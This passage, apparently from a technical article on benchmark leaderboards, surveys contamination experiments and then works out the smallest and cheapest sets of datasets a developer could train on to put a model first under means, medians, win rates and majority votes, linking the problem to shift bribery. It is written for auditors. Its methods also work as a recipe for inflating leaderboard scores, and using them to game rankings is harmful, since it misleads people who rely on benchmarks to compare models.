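| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

The average score was 56.0 without any filter, and five of the ten models trained to target a single benchmark had a lower average. Targeting all ten benchmarks gave the best average, but lower scores on MMLU, TriviaQA and WinoGrande than targeting each one alone. Gains from separate training runs therefore can't simply be added together.

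Researchers now commonly use benchmarks to guide data selection. *OPUS* (2026) selects data throughout pretraining using a reference set of 30 million tokens from the documents most similar to a benchmark's validation questions. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects 30 billion tokens from a pool of 150 billion and evaluates the result on six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA.

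### Effects on datasets outside the chosen set

Experiments have found that training a model on some datasets can raise, lower or not change its scores on others, depending on how similar the datasets are and how narrow the training is.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how far a gain spreads. They split a benchmark's questions in half and trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark from a similar field. In some runs they trained it on exact copies of the questions, and in others on "semantic duplicates", which pose the same underlying problem in a different form.

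| Benchmark and training data | Before | Half trained on | Half held back | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning), exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| MBPP (programming), exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR the model improved as much on questions it had never seen as on those it had practised, but not on the control. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, since the model has learned something about the benchmark that doesn't extend to related tests. The evidence from the controls is fairly weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the MuSR control, so its reasoning might have improved without raising its score, and the ZebraLogic control consists of science questions, not puzzles. The programming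 results suggest that gains can extend to a related test, since training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

Training Olmo 3 on texts that were close to the benchmark questions in topic but did not pose the same problems did not produce these gains. Its MuSR and MBPP scores barely moved, and its ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%.

The researchers also tested an amount of contamination that could occur by accident. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of half the MuSR questions, four for each question. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the questions than the same models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got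 worse.

Whether BETR's gains carried over to other benchmarks depended on the variety of its targets. When the researchers selected data to match 39 benchmarks outside the original ten, the models averaged 65.0 on those ten, slightly above the 64.8 from the general-purpose filter. Going from one target benchmark to five did not improve scores on unseen tests, but scores rose steadily as the researchers added more. When they targeted the original ten instead, the models averaged 44.2 on the 39 others, below the 46.3 from the general-purpose filter.

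How much a score rises also depends on the training method. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, fine-tuning on example answers raised scores only on the benchmark that had leaked into pretraining, and this effect grew with model size. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones, raised scores on both that benchmark and one that had not leaked.

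Scores on unrelated tests fall most when a model is trained only on benchmark data. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on all the training sets in their study, then gave it three tests unrelated to that data. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68.2% to 61.0%, its HumanEval score fell from 26.8 to 8.5, and its score for summarising news articles fell from 8.7 to 0.3. A further round of general instruction training restored the summarising score almost completely. The HumanEval score recovered only to 20.7, compared with 28.7 for a model that had not been trained on the benchmark data. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an extreme case, and a developer who mixed the benchmark data with general text would probably see smaller losses.

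Training on one dataset can also raise the score on another that closely resembles it. HELM-lite has two scenarios from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google: NQ-Open, which supplies a passage to consult, and NQ-Closed, which doesn't. When Hasan and colleagues trained on NQ-Open but left out NQ-Closed, the largest BART model still scored 71% on NQ-Closed and the smallest scored 73%. The leaderboard record was 50.2%, so both would have taken first place. The middle-sized BART scored only 15%, for no obvious reason.

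### Preparation or distortion?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues defend training on the test task by comparing it to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent method. Developers under competitive pressure will likewise use what they know about a test, and outsiders can't reliably detect it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore favour giving every model the same preparation before scoring it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend making this a standard part of evaluation.

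Preparing for a test can improve something other than what the test is meant to measure. Newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored it the way ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored, by the probability of each answer's text. The advantage may have come from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than from greater knowledge. That skill is real, but few people use MMLU to measure it.

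Spiesberger and colleagues consider a broader version of the defence, that a model trained on every common kind of task may be useful in practice even though it generalises poorly to unfamiliar ones. They accept this but say developers should then state openly that their scores no longer measure performance on new kinds of problem. They add that interpolating between familiar examples, even perfectly, may not amount to handling new ones.

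The experiments suggest judging a gain by whether it extends to benchmarks the training did not target. When data raises the average score on ten such tests, as BETR's broad selection did, the gain can reasonably be called ordinary improvement. A 20-point gain on one benchmark that leaves related benchmarks unchanged is much harder to describe that way. An auditor estimating how easily someone could top the leaderboard has to include both kinds of gain.

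### How an auditor should set the gains

The safest starting point is the upper bound, *G*(D) = 1 − φ(T, D), which assumes that training raises the score to 1. It needs no experiments and is realistic for public test sets, since Yang and colleagues reached 100% on three benchmarks. It overestimates the gain where even a memorising model falls short of a perfect score. The 69-million-parameter BART averaged 93.0% over the nine scenarios it had trained on, but only 73.8% on translation. The bound also overestimates the gain on private tests, where the developer has to train on similar data. An auditor who finds that a leaderboard withstands gains of this size can usually stop there.

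Otherwise the auditor should measure the gain by training the target model, or an open model of similar size, age and starting scores, on whatever data a developer could realistically obtain. The auditor should also train a second copy for equally long on unrelated data, because some of the improvement may come from extra training of any kind. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B gained 7.8 points on the held-back MuSR questions from clean data alone. The measured gain *g*(D) is the difference between the two copies' scores. If a developer might stop early, a curve of scores against training steps is more useful than one final score.

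Testing both copies on every dataset, not just the one trained on, adds little work. Repeating the experiment for each dataset produces a table with the gains on the diagonal and the side effects everywhere else. Because the effects of separate runs don't add up exactly, the auditor should then train one model on all the datasets in any set that looks sufficient and check the result.

Under the arithmetic mean, T reaches the top only if its gains on the chosen datasets, minus its losses on all the others, at least equal the total by which it trails the leader. In the four-model example, T needs 1.05. Perfect scores on D1 and D5 would add 1.20, leaving 0.15 to spare, so T would fall short if it lost more than an average of 0.05 on the other three datasets. The set of D1, D2 and D4, which is cheaper to train on, would add 1.15 and fail at the same average loss on the other two. Under a rule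 that uses only rankings, a loss matters only if it drops T below another model. T is already last on every dataset in the example, so lower scores would not affect its ranking.

The upper bound should assume no loss on other tests. For a developer who keeps the training data varied, a loss of about 2 points is a fair guess, because the BETR models that targeted ten benchmarks scored about that much lower on other tests than models trained on data from the general-purpose filter. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest a loss of 7 points or more for a developer who trains on benchmark data alone.

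The upper bound can fail when datasets are closely related. It limits the gain on each dataset the developer trains on, but leaves out any gain that this training produces on similar datasets, as happened with Natural Questions. The developer could then need fewer datasets than calculated. An auditor can account for this by grouping closely related datasets and treating each group as a single training choice that raises all its scores.

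## Finding the smallest and cheapest sets under means and medians

The arithmetic mean and the median are the easiest rules to solve. Training T doesn't change any other model's mean or median, so T has one fixed target, the highest mean or median among its rivals. Gordienko and colleagues prove a formula for the smallest set of datasets under each rule. We first assume that training gives T a perfect score on every chosen dataset.

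### The mean: largest gains first

T's mean is 0.51 and the leader's is 0.72, so T's deficit is 0.21. A gain on one dataset raises T's mean by a fifth of that gain, so T needs a total gain of 5 × 0.21 = 1.05. In general, the total gain must be at least *m* × Δ, where *m* is the number of datasets and Δ is the deficit.

Among all sets of a given size, the one with the largest gains has the largest total. If that set falls short, every other set of the same size does too. The developer can therefore sort the datasets by gain and add them in order until the total is large enough:

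*k* = the smallest number for which *G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₖ ≥ *m* × Δ

Here *G*₁ is the largest gain, *G*₂ the second largest, and so on.

| Dataset added | Gain | Total gain | T's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| D3 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| D2 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| D1 | 0.40 | 2.15 | 0.94 |
| D4 | 0.30 | 2.45 | 1.00 |

The total exceeds 1.05 at the second dataset, so *k* is 2 and T's mean rises to 0.77. If the total over all the datasets were still too small, *k* would be infinite. That can't happen when perfect scores are possible, because T's mean can reach 1.

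The overall means alone are enough to put limits on *k*. No single gain exceeds 1, so T needs to train on at least *m* × Δ datasets. T's largest gains average at least as much as its gains across all datasets, which average 1 minus its mean score. T therefore never needs more than *m* × Δ divided by that overall average gain, rounded up. For T these limits are 2 and 3. On a leaderboard with 57 datasets, a model with a mean of 0.70 behind a leader with 0.80 would need to train on between 6 and 19 datasets.

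### Why low starting scores attract the developer

D5 comes first because T scores only 0.20 on it, which leaves 0.80 to gain. The mean counts all of that gain, including the part above B's 0.55, the best score of any rival. How far T trails its rivals on a dataset does not directly affect the choice.

The assumption of a perfect score is also most doubtful on datasets where the current score is low, because the task may be hard to learn. An auditor who has time to measure only a few gains should start with the datasets at the top of the sorted list, since *k* depends on them most.

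Each score is capped at 1, which limits how much any one dataset can raise the mean. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a few outlying tasks can dominate a mean. They studied programs that play Atari games, where researchers usually score random play as 0 and an average human as 1, so a program can score well above 1. If D5 used such a scale and training could raise T's score on it to 1.25, training on D5 alone would raise T's mean to A's.

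### Unequal weights and rescaled scores

On a leaderboard with a weighted mean, the developer multiplies each gain by the dataset's weight before sorting. The total must then reach the deficit in weighted means. Suppose D1, D2 and D3 each count for 25%, D4 for 20% and D5 for 5%:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Gain × weight | 0.100 | 0.1125 | 0.125 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

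T now trails A by 0.215 (0.5625 to 0.7775), and D5 has gone from the most useful dataset to the least useful. *k* is still 2, but the developer can now choose D1 and D3, which together cost 5 and fit the budget. No sufficient pair fit the budget with equal weights.

Testing software can also set the weights. According to *groups and benchmarks*, part of the manual for the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, the program weights each dataset in a group by its number of questions unless the user asks for equal weights. By default, the largest MMLU subject, with 1,534 of the 14,042 questions, would count for 10.9% of the average, compared with 1.8% under equal weights. If training costs were also proportional to the number of questions, a subject's size would not affect the gain per dollar, and the subjects with the lowest scores would be the best value for money.

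Some leaderboards rescale scores before averaging, as Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains for the Open LLM Leaderboard. A common method sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1. A raw gain of 0.30 then becomes 0.40 on a test with four options per question and 0.60 on a test with two, so the developer has to sort the rescaled gains rather than the raw ones.

AA-Briefcase is the only evaluation in Artificial Analysis' index that produces Elo ratings. To convert a rating to a score, the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so 100 Elo points add 0.0075 to the index. A stronger T could normally lower its rivals' Elo ratings, but Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so the rivals' scores stay fixed, as the formula requires.

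### The median: enough scores above a threshold

To top a leaderboard ranked by median, T must reach the highest median among its rivals, which is A's 0.80 in the example. With five datasets, the median is the third-highest score, so T needs to score 0.80 or more on at least three of them. With *m* datasets, it needs scores that high on at least half of them, rounded up.

The developer counts the datasets on which T already reaches the threshold. The median deficit is how many more T needs for its median to reach the threshold. T's deficit is 3 because its best score, 0.70, is below the threshold. Training on one dataset can move only one score across the threshold, so no set smaller than the deficit can work. Any set of that size works if training can move T's score across the threshold on every dataset in it. *k* therefore equals the deficit if there are enough such datasets, and is infinite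 otherwise.

If T can get a perfect score on every dataset, training on any three of the five is enough under the median, and its scores on the other two have no effect. Agarwal and colleagues criticise the median because a program can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. A developer can therefore ignore almost half the datasets on the leaderboard.

The median also requires smaller gains than the mean. T needs 0.10 on D4, 0.20 on D1 and 0.25 on D2 to reach 0.80 on all three, a total of 0.55 compared with 1.05 under the mean. If large gains are hard to achieve, the best datasets to train on are those where T is already close to the threshold, and D5 would be the worst choice even though it is the best under the mean.

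### Bringing in costs

Under the median, costs make the problem only slightly harder. Every dataset that can cross the threshold contributes one score, so the developer sorts these datasets by cost and takes the cheapest ones until they cover the deficit. In the example, these are D1, D4 and D2, at a total cost of 4. The cheapest set is also always a smallest one, because an extra dataset would add to the cost without being needed.

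Under the mean, datasets differ in both gain and cost, so the smallest set may not be the cheapest. Sorting by gain finds the smallest set, D5 and D3, which costs 10, while the cheapest set, D1, D2 and D4, costs 4.

Finding the cheapest set is a **covering knapsack problem**. In the ordinary knapsack problem, someone packs the most valuable items they can without exceeding a weight limit. In the covering version, they reach a required total at the lowest cost. Let *x*(D) be 1 if the developer trains on dataset D and 0 if not. The problem is then:

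minimise the sum of *c*(D) × *x*(D), provided that the sum of *G*(D) × *x*(D) is at least *m* × Δ

A method called dynamic programming solves it exactly when costs are whole numbers. It considers the datasets one at a time and records the largest gain available for each amount of money:

| Datasets considered | Spend up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
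| D1, D2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| D1 to D3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| D1 to D4 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| D1 to D5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.15 |

Each entry is the better of two options. The developer can leave the new dataset out and keep the entry directly above, or include it and use the remaining units on the earlier datasets. With 4 units, for example, including D4 leaves 3, which is enough to gain 0.85 from D1 and D2. Adding D4's 0.30 gives 1.15, the first entry in the bottom row to reach 1.05, so the lowest cost is 4.

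The table stays manageable on real leaderboards. *A note on "Approximation schemes for a subclass of subset selection problems"* (Bentz and Le Bodic, 2016) gives the time to fill it as proportional to the number of items times their total cost. If each MMLU subject cost one unit per question, the table would have about 800,000 entries, whereas the 57 subjects have more than 10¹⁷ possible subsets.

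Very finely specified costs could make the table too large, but rounding solves this. Bentz and Le Bodic start from a rough solution that costs at most twice the minimum and use it to choose a rounding unit. They round every cost up to a multiple of that unit and solve the rounded problem exactly. The developer can choose in advance how far the result may exceed the true minimum, such as 1%. Training costs are usually rough estimates, so a coarse unit is often precise enough.

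The developer can also choose which datasets to leave out, a conversion described in the textbook chapter *0-1 Knapsack problem*. Training on all of them would cost 14 and gain 2.45, which is 1.40 more than T needs. The developer then tries to save as much money as possible while giving up at most 1.40 of gain. Leaving out D3 and D5 saves 10 and gives up 1.30.

The two versions have the same exact solution, but a nearly optimal answer to one can be a poor answer to the other. Leaving out D2 and D5 instead saves 8, which is 80% of the best possible saving, but the remaining datasets cost 6, which is 50% more than necessary. More generally, approximation guarantees don't carry over between the two versions, as Ciccarelli, Furini and colleagues (2026) note in *Inclusion-wise extremal knapsack problems are (mostly) hard to approximate*. An auditor using standard knapsack software should therefore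 compute an exact solution.

### Shortcuts that can overstate the cost

One shortcut is to pick datasets in order of gain per unit of cost. Here that order is D1, D4, D2, D5, D3, and the first three happen to form the cheapest set. According to *On Approximating (Sparse) Covering Integer Programs* (2018), the shortcut works well when each item's cost is small compared with the total cost of the solution.

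The shortcut can fail when a single dataset is expensive. If A's mean were 0.75, T would need a total gain of 1.20, and the first three datasets would fall short by 0.05. The shortcut would then add D5, bringing the total cost to 10, although D1, D3 and D4 provide exactly 1.20 at a cost of 6.

Removing unnecessary datasets from a plan doesn't guarantee a low cost either. With the original requirement of 1.05, eight sets are sufficient but would fail if any one of their datasets were removed. Their costs range from 4 to 10. If an auditor finds one such set, its cost is an upper limit on the minimum cost of reaching the top, but the minimum may be much lower.

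### If training closes only part of the gap

In practice, training may close only part of the gap between T's score and 1, or none of it on some datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's training data contained all of GSM8K, yet the model did no better on it than one trained without the leaked data. If training on D5 brought no gain in the example, the smallest set under the mean would grow from two datasets to three, though the cheapest would still cost 4.

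Suppose instead that training closes the same share of the gap on every dataset:

| Share of each gap closed | Mean: smallest set | Mean: lowest cost | Median: smallest set | Median: lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 90% | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 60% | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 13 | impossible | impossible |
| 40% | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

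Under the mean, as training closes less of each gap, the lowest cost rises well before the number of datasets needed does. When training closes 90% of each gap, two datasets are still enough, but the lowest cost rises from 4 to 6, which exceeds the developer's budget of 5. The set that cost 4 provided only 0.10 more than T needed, so it stops working once training closes less than about 91% of each gap.

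Under the median, the answer stays the same for longer and then changes abruptly. At 50%, T can reach 0.85 on D4 and exactly 0.80 on D1, but only 0.775 on D2, so it can't get a third score across the threshold even by training on all five datasets. Under the mean, T can still win by training on every dataset except D4.

Very small gains can put a model first only if it is already near the top. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, five leaked copies of a test set gave an advantage of more than 2 points in nearly every comparison after post-training. If a developer gained only 2 points (0.02) on each dataset, training on the whole leaderboard would raise the mean by 0.02, which is enough only for a model already within 0.02 of the leader.

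### If training lowers other scores

A set that looks sufficient can also fail if training on it lowers scores on other datasets. If training on D5 and D3 lowers T's score by 0.10 on each of the other three datasets, T's mean is 0.71, below A's 0.72. No other pair would work either, because D5 and D3 have the largest combined gain.

The sorting method still works if this loss is the same on every dataset left out. With a loss of 0.10, training on a dataset brings its usual gain and also avoids the loss, so each dataset is worth 0.10 more. The required total rises by 0.10 for each of the five datasets, from 1.05 to 1.55. D5 and D3 are now worth 0.90 and 0.60, which leaves T short by 0.05, so the smallest set has three datasets. The cheapest is D1, D2 and D3, at a cost of 7.

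Under the median, the same loss would make no difference. If T trained on D1, D2 and D4, its median would stay above the threshold even if its other two scores fell to zero. A loss would matter only if a model needed its score on an untrained dataset to stay above the threshold.

Losses that depend on the combination of datasets are harder to handle because a dataset no longer has a fixed value. For example, training on D3 might harm D4 only when D5 is also in the mixture. The developer can still use sorting and the knapsack table to find promising sets, but has to train on each one to find out whether it works.

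## Finding the smallest set under win rates and majority votes

Under the mean and the median, T has to reach a single number that its own training can't change. Under rules based on rankings, the target isn't fixed. When T rises to first place on a dataset, every model it passes drops a place there, so T's gains lower some rivals' overall results. These drops vary in size, so a set of datasets that takes T past A may leave it behind B. The developer needs one set that puts T ahead of every rival at once.

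### Mean win rate: a separate gap for each rival

Training T on a dataset can lower rivals' win rates as well as raise T's own, so Gordienko and colleagues measure how much each dataset narrows the gap between T and one particular rival. For a dataset D and a rival R, the **pairwise gain** *q*(D, R) is the rise in T's win rate on D plus the fall in R's win rate on D when T trains on D.

On D1, for example, training moves T from last to first and raises its win rate from 0.25 to 1. Model A drops from first to second, so its win rate falls from 1 to 0.75. The pairwise gain of D1 against A is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

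When no scores are tied, this is easier to count in Borda points. T gains a point for every model it passes, and R loses a point if T passes it. So the pairwise gain in points is the number of models ahead of T on the dataset, plus one if R is among them. On D1 the gain is 3 + 1 = 4 points, and dividing by the number of models gives 1 again.

To catch R, T needs pairwise gains that add up to at least *m* times R's lead in mean win rate. T is last on every dataset in the example, so each dataset has a pairwise gain of 1 against each rival, but the leads differ:

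| Rival | Mean win rate | Lead over T | Total gain needed (5 × lead) | Datasets needed against this rival alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 4 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 2 |

Against one rival, the developer can sort the datasets by pairwise gain and add them in order, just as under the mean. Against all of them, the sorted lists may disagree about which dataset comes first. Gordienko and colleagues therefore state the problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. As before, *x*(D) is 1 if the developer trains on D and 0 if not:

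minimise the sum of *x*(D), provided that, for every rival R, the sum of *q*(D, R) × *x*(D) is at least *m* × Δ(R)

Here Δ(R) is R's lead over T in mean win rate, or 0 if R has no lead. The minimum is *k*. To find the cheapest set instead of the smallest, the developer minimises the sum of *c*(D) × *x*(D) under the same conditions.

In the example, any four datasets satisfy all three conditions. T then has 12 Borda points, and A falls from 14 to 10. With three datasets, T would have 9 points and A would have 11, so *k* is 4. The cheapest four are D1 to D4, which cost 8 and exceed the developer's budget of 5.

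Under mean win rate, T has to train on many datasets because each one can contribute at most 1 to its total, however badly T did there before. Suppose a leaderboard has hundreds of models, T beats half of them on every dataset, and the leader has a mean win rate of 0.95. If T trains on a share *s* of the datasets and comes first on each of those, its mean win rate becomes *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*), which reaches 0.95 only when *s* is 0.90. T's gains barely lower the leader's win rate, since the leader drops at most one place among hundreds on each dataset.

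### Pairwise majority: enough wins against each rival

Under pairwise majority, the only datasets that help T against R are those on which R beats it. Call this set *L*(R). Training on one of them turns a lost comparison into a won one, while training anywhere else changes nothing between the two models. The deficit against R is the number of extra datasets on which T must match or beat R to reach half of the total. Gordienko and colleagues' program for this rule is:

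minimise the sum of *x*(D), provided that, for every rival R, the number of chosen datasets in *L*(R) is at least the deficit against R

All three rivals beat T on all five datasets, so T has a deficit of 3 against each. Any three datasets are enough, and the cheapest three are D1, D2 and D4, at a cost of 4. The four rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Smallest set | Lowest cost | Possible with a budget of 5? |
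|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 4 | yes |
| Median | 3 | 4 | yes |
| Mean win rate | 4 | 8 | no |
| Pairwise majority | 3 | 4 | yes |

Pairwise majority also limits *k* to half the datasets, rounded up, because training on any half puts T first there, which is enough to pass the test against every rival. However weak T is, *k* is at most 12 on a leaderboard of 24 tasks and 29 on one of 57 subjects. Mean win rate has no such limit. If T is last on all 24 tasks, one rival is first on all of them, and thousands of models lie between, T has to train on all 24.

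Both results assume that training puts T first on each chosen dataset, which doesn't require a perfect score. If training closed only 60% of the gap between T's score and 1, T would still be first on all five datasets in the example, so neither result would change. The lowest cost under the arithmetic mean would change.

At 50%, T only ties with A on D1, D3 and D4 and stays behind A on D2. Under mean win rate, T needs all five datasets, at a cost of 14, because a tie with T does not lower a rival's win rate. Under pairwise majority, a tie counts in T's favour, so three datasets are still enough. But D2 no longer helps against A, so the cheapest set is D1, D3 and D4, at a cost of 6.

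### Beating each rival separately is not enough

T's uniformly low ranks make the first example unusually simple, since a set that overcomes A also overcomes B and C. On another invented leaderboard, T faces three rivals called X, Y and Z:

| Dataset | Order before training | Rivals that beat T |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | X, Z, T, Y | X, Z |
| D2 | Z, X, T, Y | X, Z |
| D3 | X, Y, T, Z | X, Y |
| D4 | Y, Z, T, X | Y, Z |
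| D5 | Y, T, X, Z | Y |

Each rival beats T on three of the five datasets, so under pairwise majority T needs one more win against each. Training on one suitable dataset would be enough to beat any one rival, but no single dataset helps against all three. D1 and D2 don't help against Y, D3 doesn't help against Z, D4 doesn't help against X, and D5 helps only against Y. T therefore has to train on two datasets, such as D1 and D4.

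An auditor who considers only the toughest rival can thus underestimate *k*. Gordienko and colleagues prove that the number of benchmarks needed to beat any single rival is a lower bound on *k*, under both mean win rate and pairwise majority. The bound is still useful because it is quick to compute. If T would need most of the leaderboard's benchmarks just to meet the bound, the auditor may not need the exact value of *k*.

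Under mean win rate, the same leaderboard gives a different answer. X has 9 Borda points, Y has 8, Z has 7 and T has 6. The pairwise gains, in points, are:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Needed** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

D1 alone meets all three requirements. After training on it, T has 8 points, X has dropped to 8, Y still has 8 and Z has 6, so T shares first place. The smallest set has one dataset under mean win rate and two under pairwise majority, whereas in the first example mean win rate required the larger set. Mean win rate is harder to top for most models on the two real leaderboards that Gordienko and colleagues study, but they caution that this does not establish a general ordering of the rules.

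### Datasets as voters

Voting theorists studied this kind of problem years before anyone applied it to leaderboards. In the earliest model of bribery, each voter has a price, and a briber who pays it can rewrite that voter's whole ballot. *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2009) made the price depend on how much the ballot changes. The briber pays a voter to swap two adjacent candidates in the voter's ranking, and can repeat this as often as the budget allows. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko also introduced shift bribery, in which every swap must involve the briber's preferred candidate, partly because it describes an ordinary election campaign, which spends money to promote its own candidate.

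Shift bribery suits benchmark-specific training because training T can move T up but can't change the order of the other models. The full match is:

| Leaderboard | Election |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Voter |
| Model | Candidate |
| Target model T | Preferred candidate |
| Order of the models on a dataset | Voter's ranking |
| Training on D, at cost *c*(D) | Bribing a voter, at a fixed price |
| Aggregation rule | Voting rule |
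| Budget β | Briber's budget |

Gordienko and colleagues prove that the match is exact in both directions. If training on a set *S* puts T on top within the budget, then bribing the corresponding voters to rank T first costs the same and produces the same rankings, so T wins the election. Conversely, if a bribery succeeds, it still succeeds at the same cost when every bribed voter puts T first, because prices are all-or-nothing and the rule is monotone. Training on the corresponding datasets then produces the same rankings at the same cost.

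The proof covers any monotone rule that uses only rankings, so it doesn't cover the mean or the median. It also assumes that a fixed procedure breaks any ties. If training could lift T only to third place on some dataset, the corresponding voter would not move T above third at any price. The problem would still be shift bribery, but the prices would no longer be all-or-nothing.

*k* can also measure how close a model came to the top, even if nobody has tried to promote it. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* gives the example of a Formula 1 season, with about 20 races as voters and the drivers as candidates. If moving a driver up is measured by the time that separated the cars, the smallest successful bribery is the smallest speed-up that would have won the championship. This can be a better measure of how close a driver came to winning than the difference in points. Two models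 with the same mean win rate can likewise have different values of *k*.

### Why finding the smallest set is NP-hard

Because the problems match, hardness results for shift bribery also apply to leaderboards. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for many well-known problems in scheduling, routing and logic. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

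The leaderboard with X, Y and Z is an example of one of these famous problems, **set cover**, where the goal is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that every item is in at least one chosen set. Here each dataset is a set, and its items are the rivals that beat T there. D1 is the set {X, Z} and D4 is {Y, Z}, so together they cover all three rivals. Gordienko and colleagues note that the program for mean win rate also becomes set cover when every pairwise gain is 0 or 1 and every required total is 1.

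Elkind and colleagues proved that shift bribery is NP-hard under the Borda count by using a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. The puzzle has 3*K* items and a list of triples of items, and asks whether some *K* of the triples contain every item exactly once. In leaderboard terms, the proof goes as follows:

1. Turn every item into a rival, and every triple into a dataset on which exactly those three rivals beat T. Training on such a dataset costs 1.
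2. Add further datasets that cost more than the whole budget. They cancel the differences that the first datasets create and leave every rival exactly 3*K* + 1 points ahead of T.
3. Give the developer a budget of *K*.

Training on *K* of the datasets that represent triples earns T three points each, or 3*K* in total. Every rival then stays one point ahead unless it loses a point, which happens only if a chosen triple contains it. T can therefore reach the top only if the chosen triples contain all 3*K* items. Since *K* triples have 3*K* places, each item must appear exactly once. A fast method for choosing datasets would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

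This construction depends on some datasets being too expensive to train on. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* proves that calculating *k* under the Borda count is NP-hard even when all datasets cost the same. Its proof starts from the problem of finding the fewest points that touch every link in a network where every point has three links. Datasets stand for points and rivals for links, and extra datasets on which T already ranks fairly high are never worth choosing. Calculating *k* under mean win rate is also NP-hard when no scores are tied.

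Not every ranking rule has this property. A table in *Algorithms for Destructive Shift Bribery* (2018) lists shift bribery as easy under plurality, which counts first places, and under *k*-approval, which counts how often a candidate ranks among a voter's top *k*. It lists the problem as NP-complete under the Borda count and under Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by the number of rivals they beat in pairwise majority contests. Gordienko and colleagues report that their program for pairwise majority is also NP-hard in general.

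### Why this protects leaderboards so little

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick started a line of research that treats computational difficulty as a defence against dishonest voting, on the grounds that a manipulation does no harm if nobody can work out how to carry it out. Elkind and colleagues placed their results in this tradition but acknowledged that "NP-hardness might not provide sufficient protection against dishonest behavior". NP-hardness means that some cases are hard, and those may be elaborate constructions like the one with triples. A developer has to solve only one case, which may be easy.

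Finding the smallest set has been easy on real leaderboards. Gordienko and colleagues solved both integer programs exactly for every model on their two leaderboards. For the larger leaderboard, they solved 4,507 problems under each rule, and each problem had 24 yes-or-no choices and 4,506 rivals to beat. They used standard solvers, which rule out large groups of sets without examining each one.

A typical solver first allows fractional choices, such as half a dataset, because the problem is then much easier. In the example with X, Y and Z, choosing half each of D1, D3 and D4 satisfies every condition under pairwise majority, for a total of 1.5, and no fractional choice has a lower total. A plan made of whole datasets must therefore include at least two, so the solver can stop once it finds a pair that works. In the first example, the fractional answer under mean win rate is 3.5, so three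 datasets can't be enough. When the fractional answer doesn't identify the smallest set, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one that includes a particular dataset and one that excludes it, and repeats the process on each.

A developer without a solver can get close to the smallest set by hand. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* analyses a simple rule for the case in which every dataset costs the same to train on. The developer trains on the dataset where T ranks lowest, then on the next lowest, until T is on top. Under the Borda count, this takes at most one more than 1.5 times the minimum number of datasets, so if the minimum is 10, the developer trains on at most 16.

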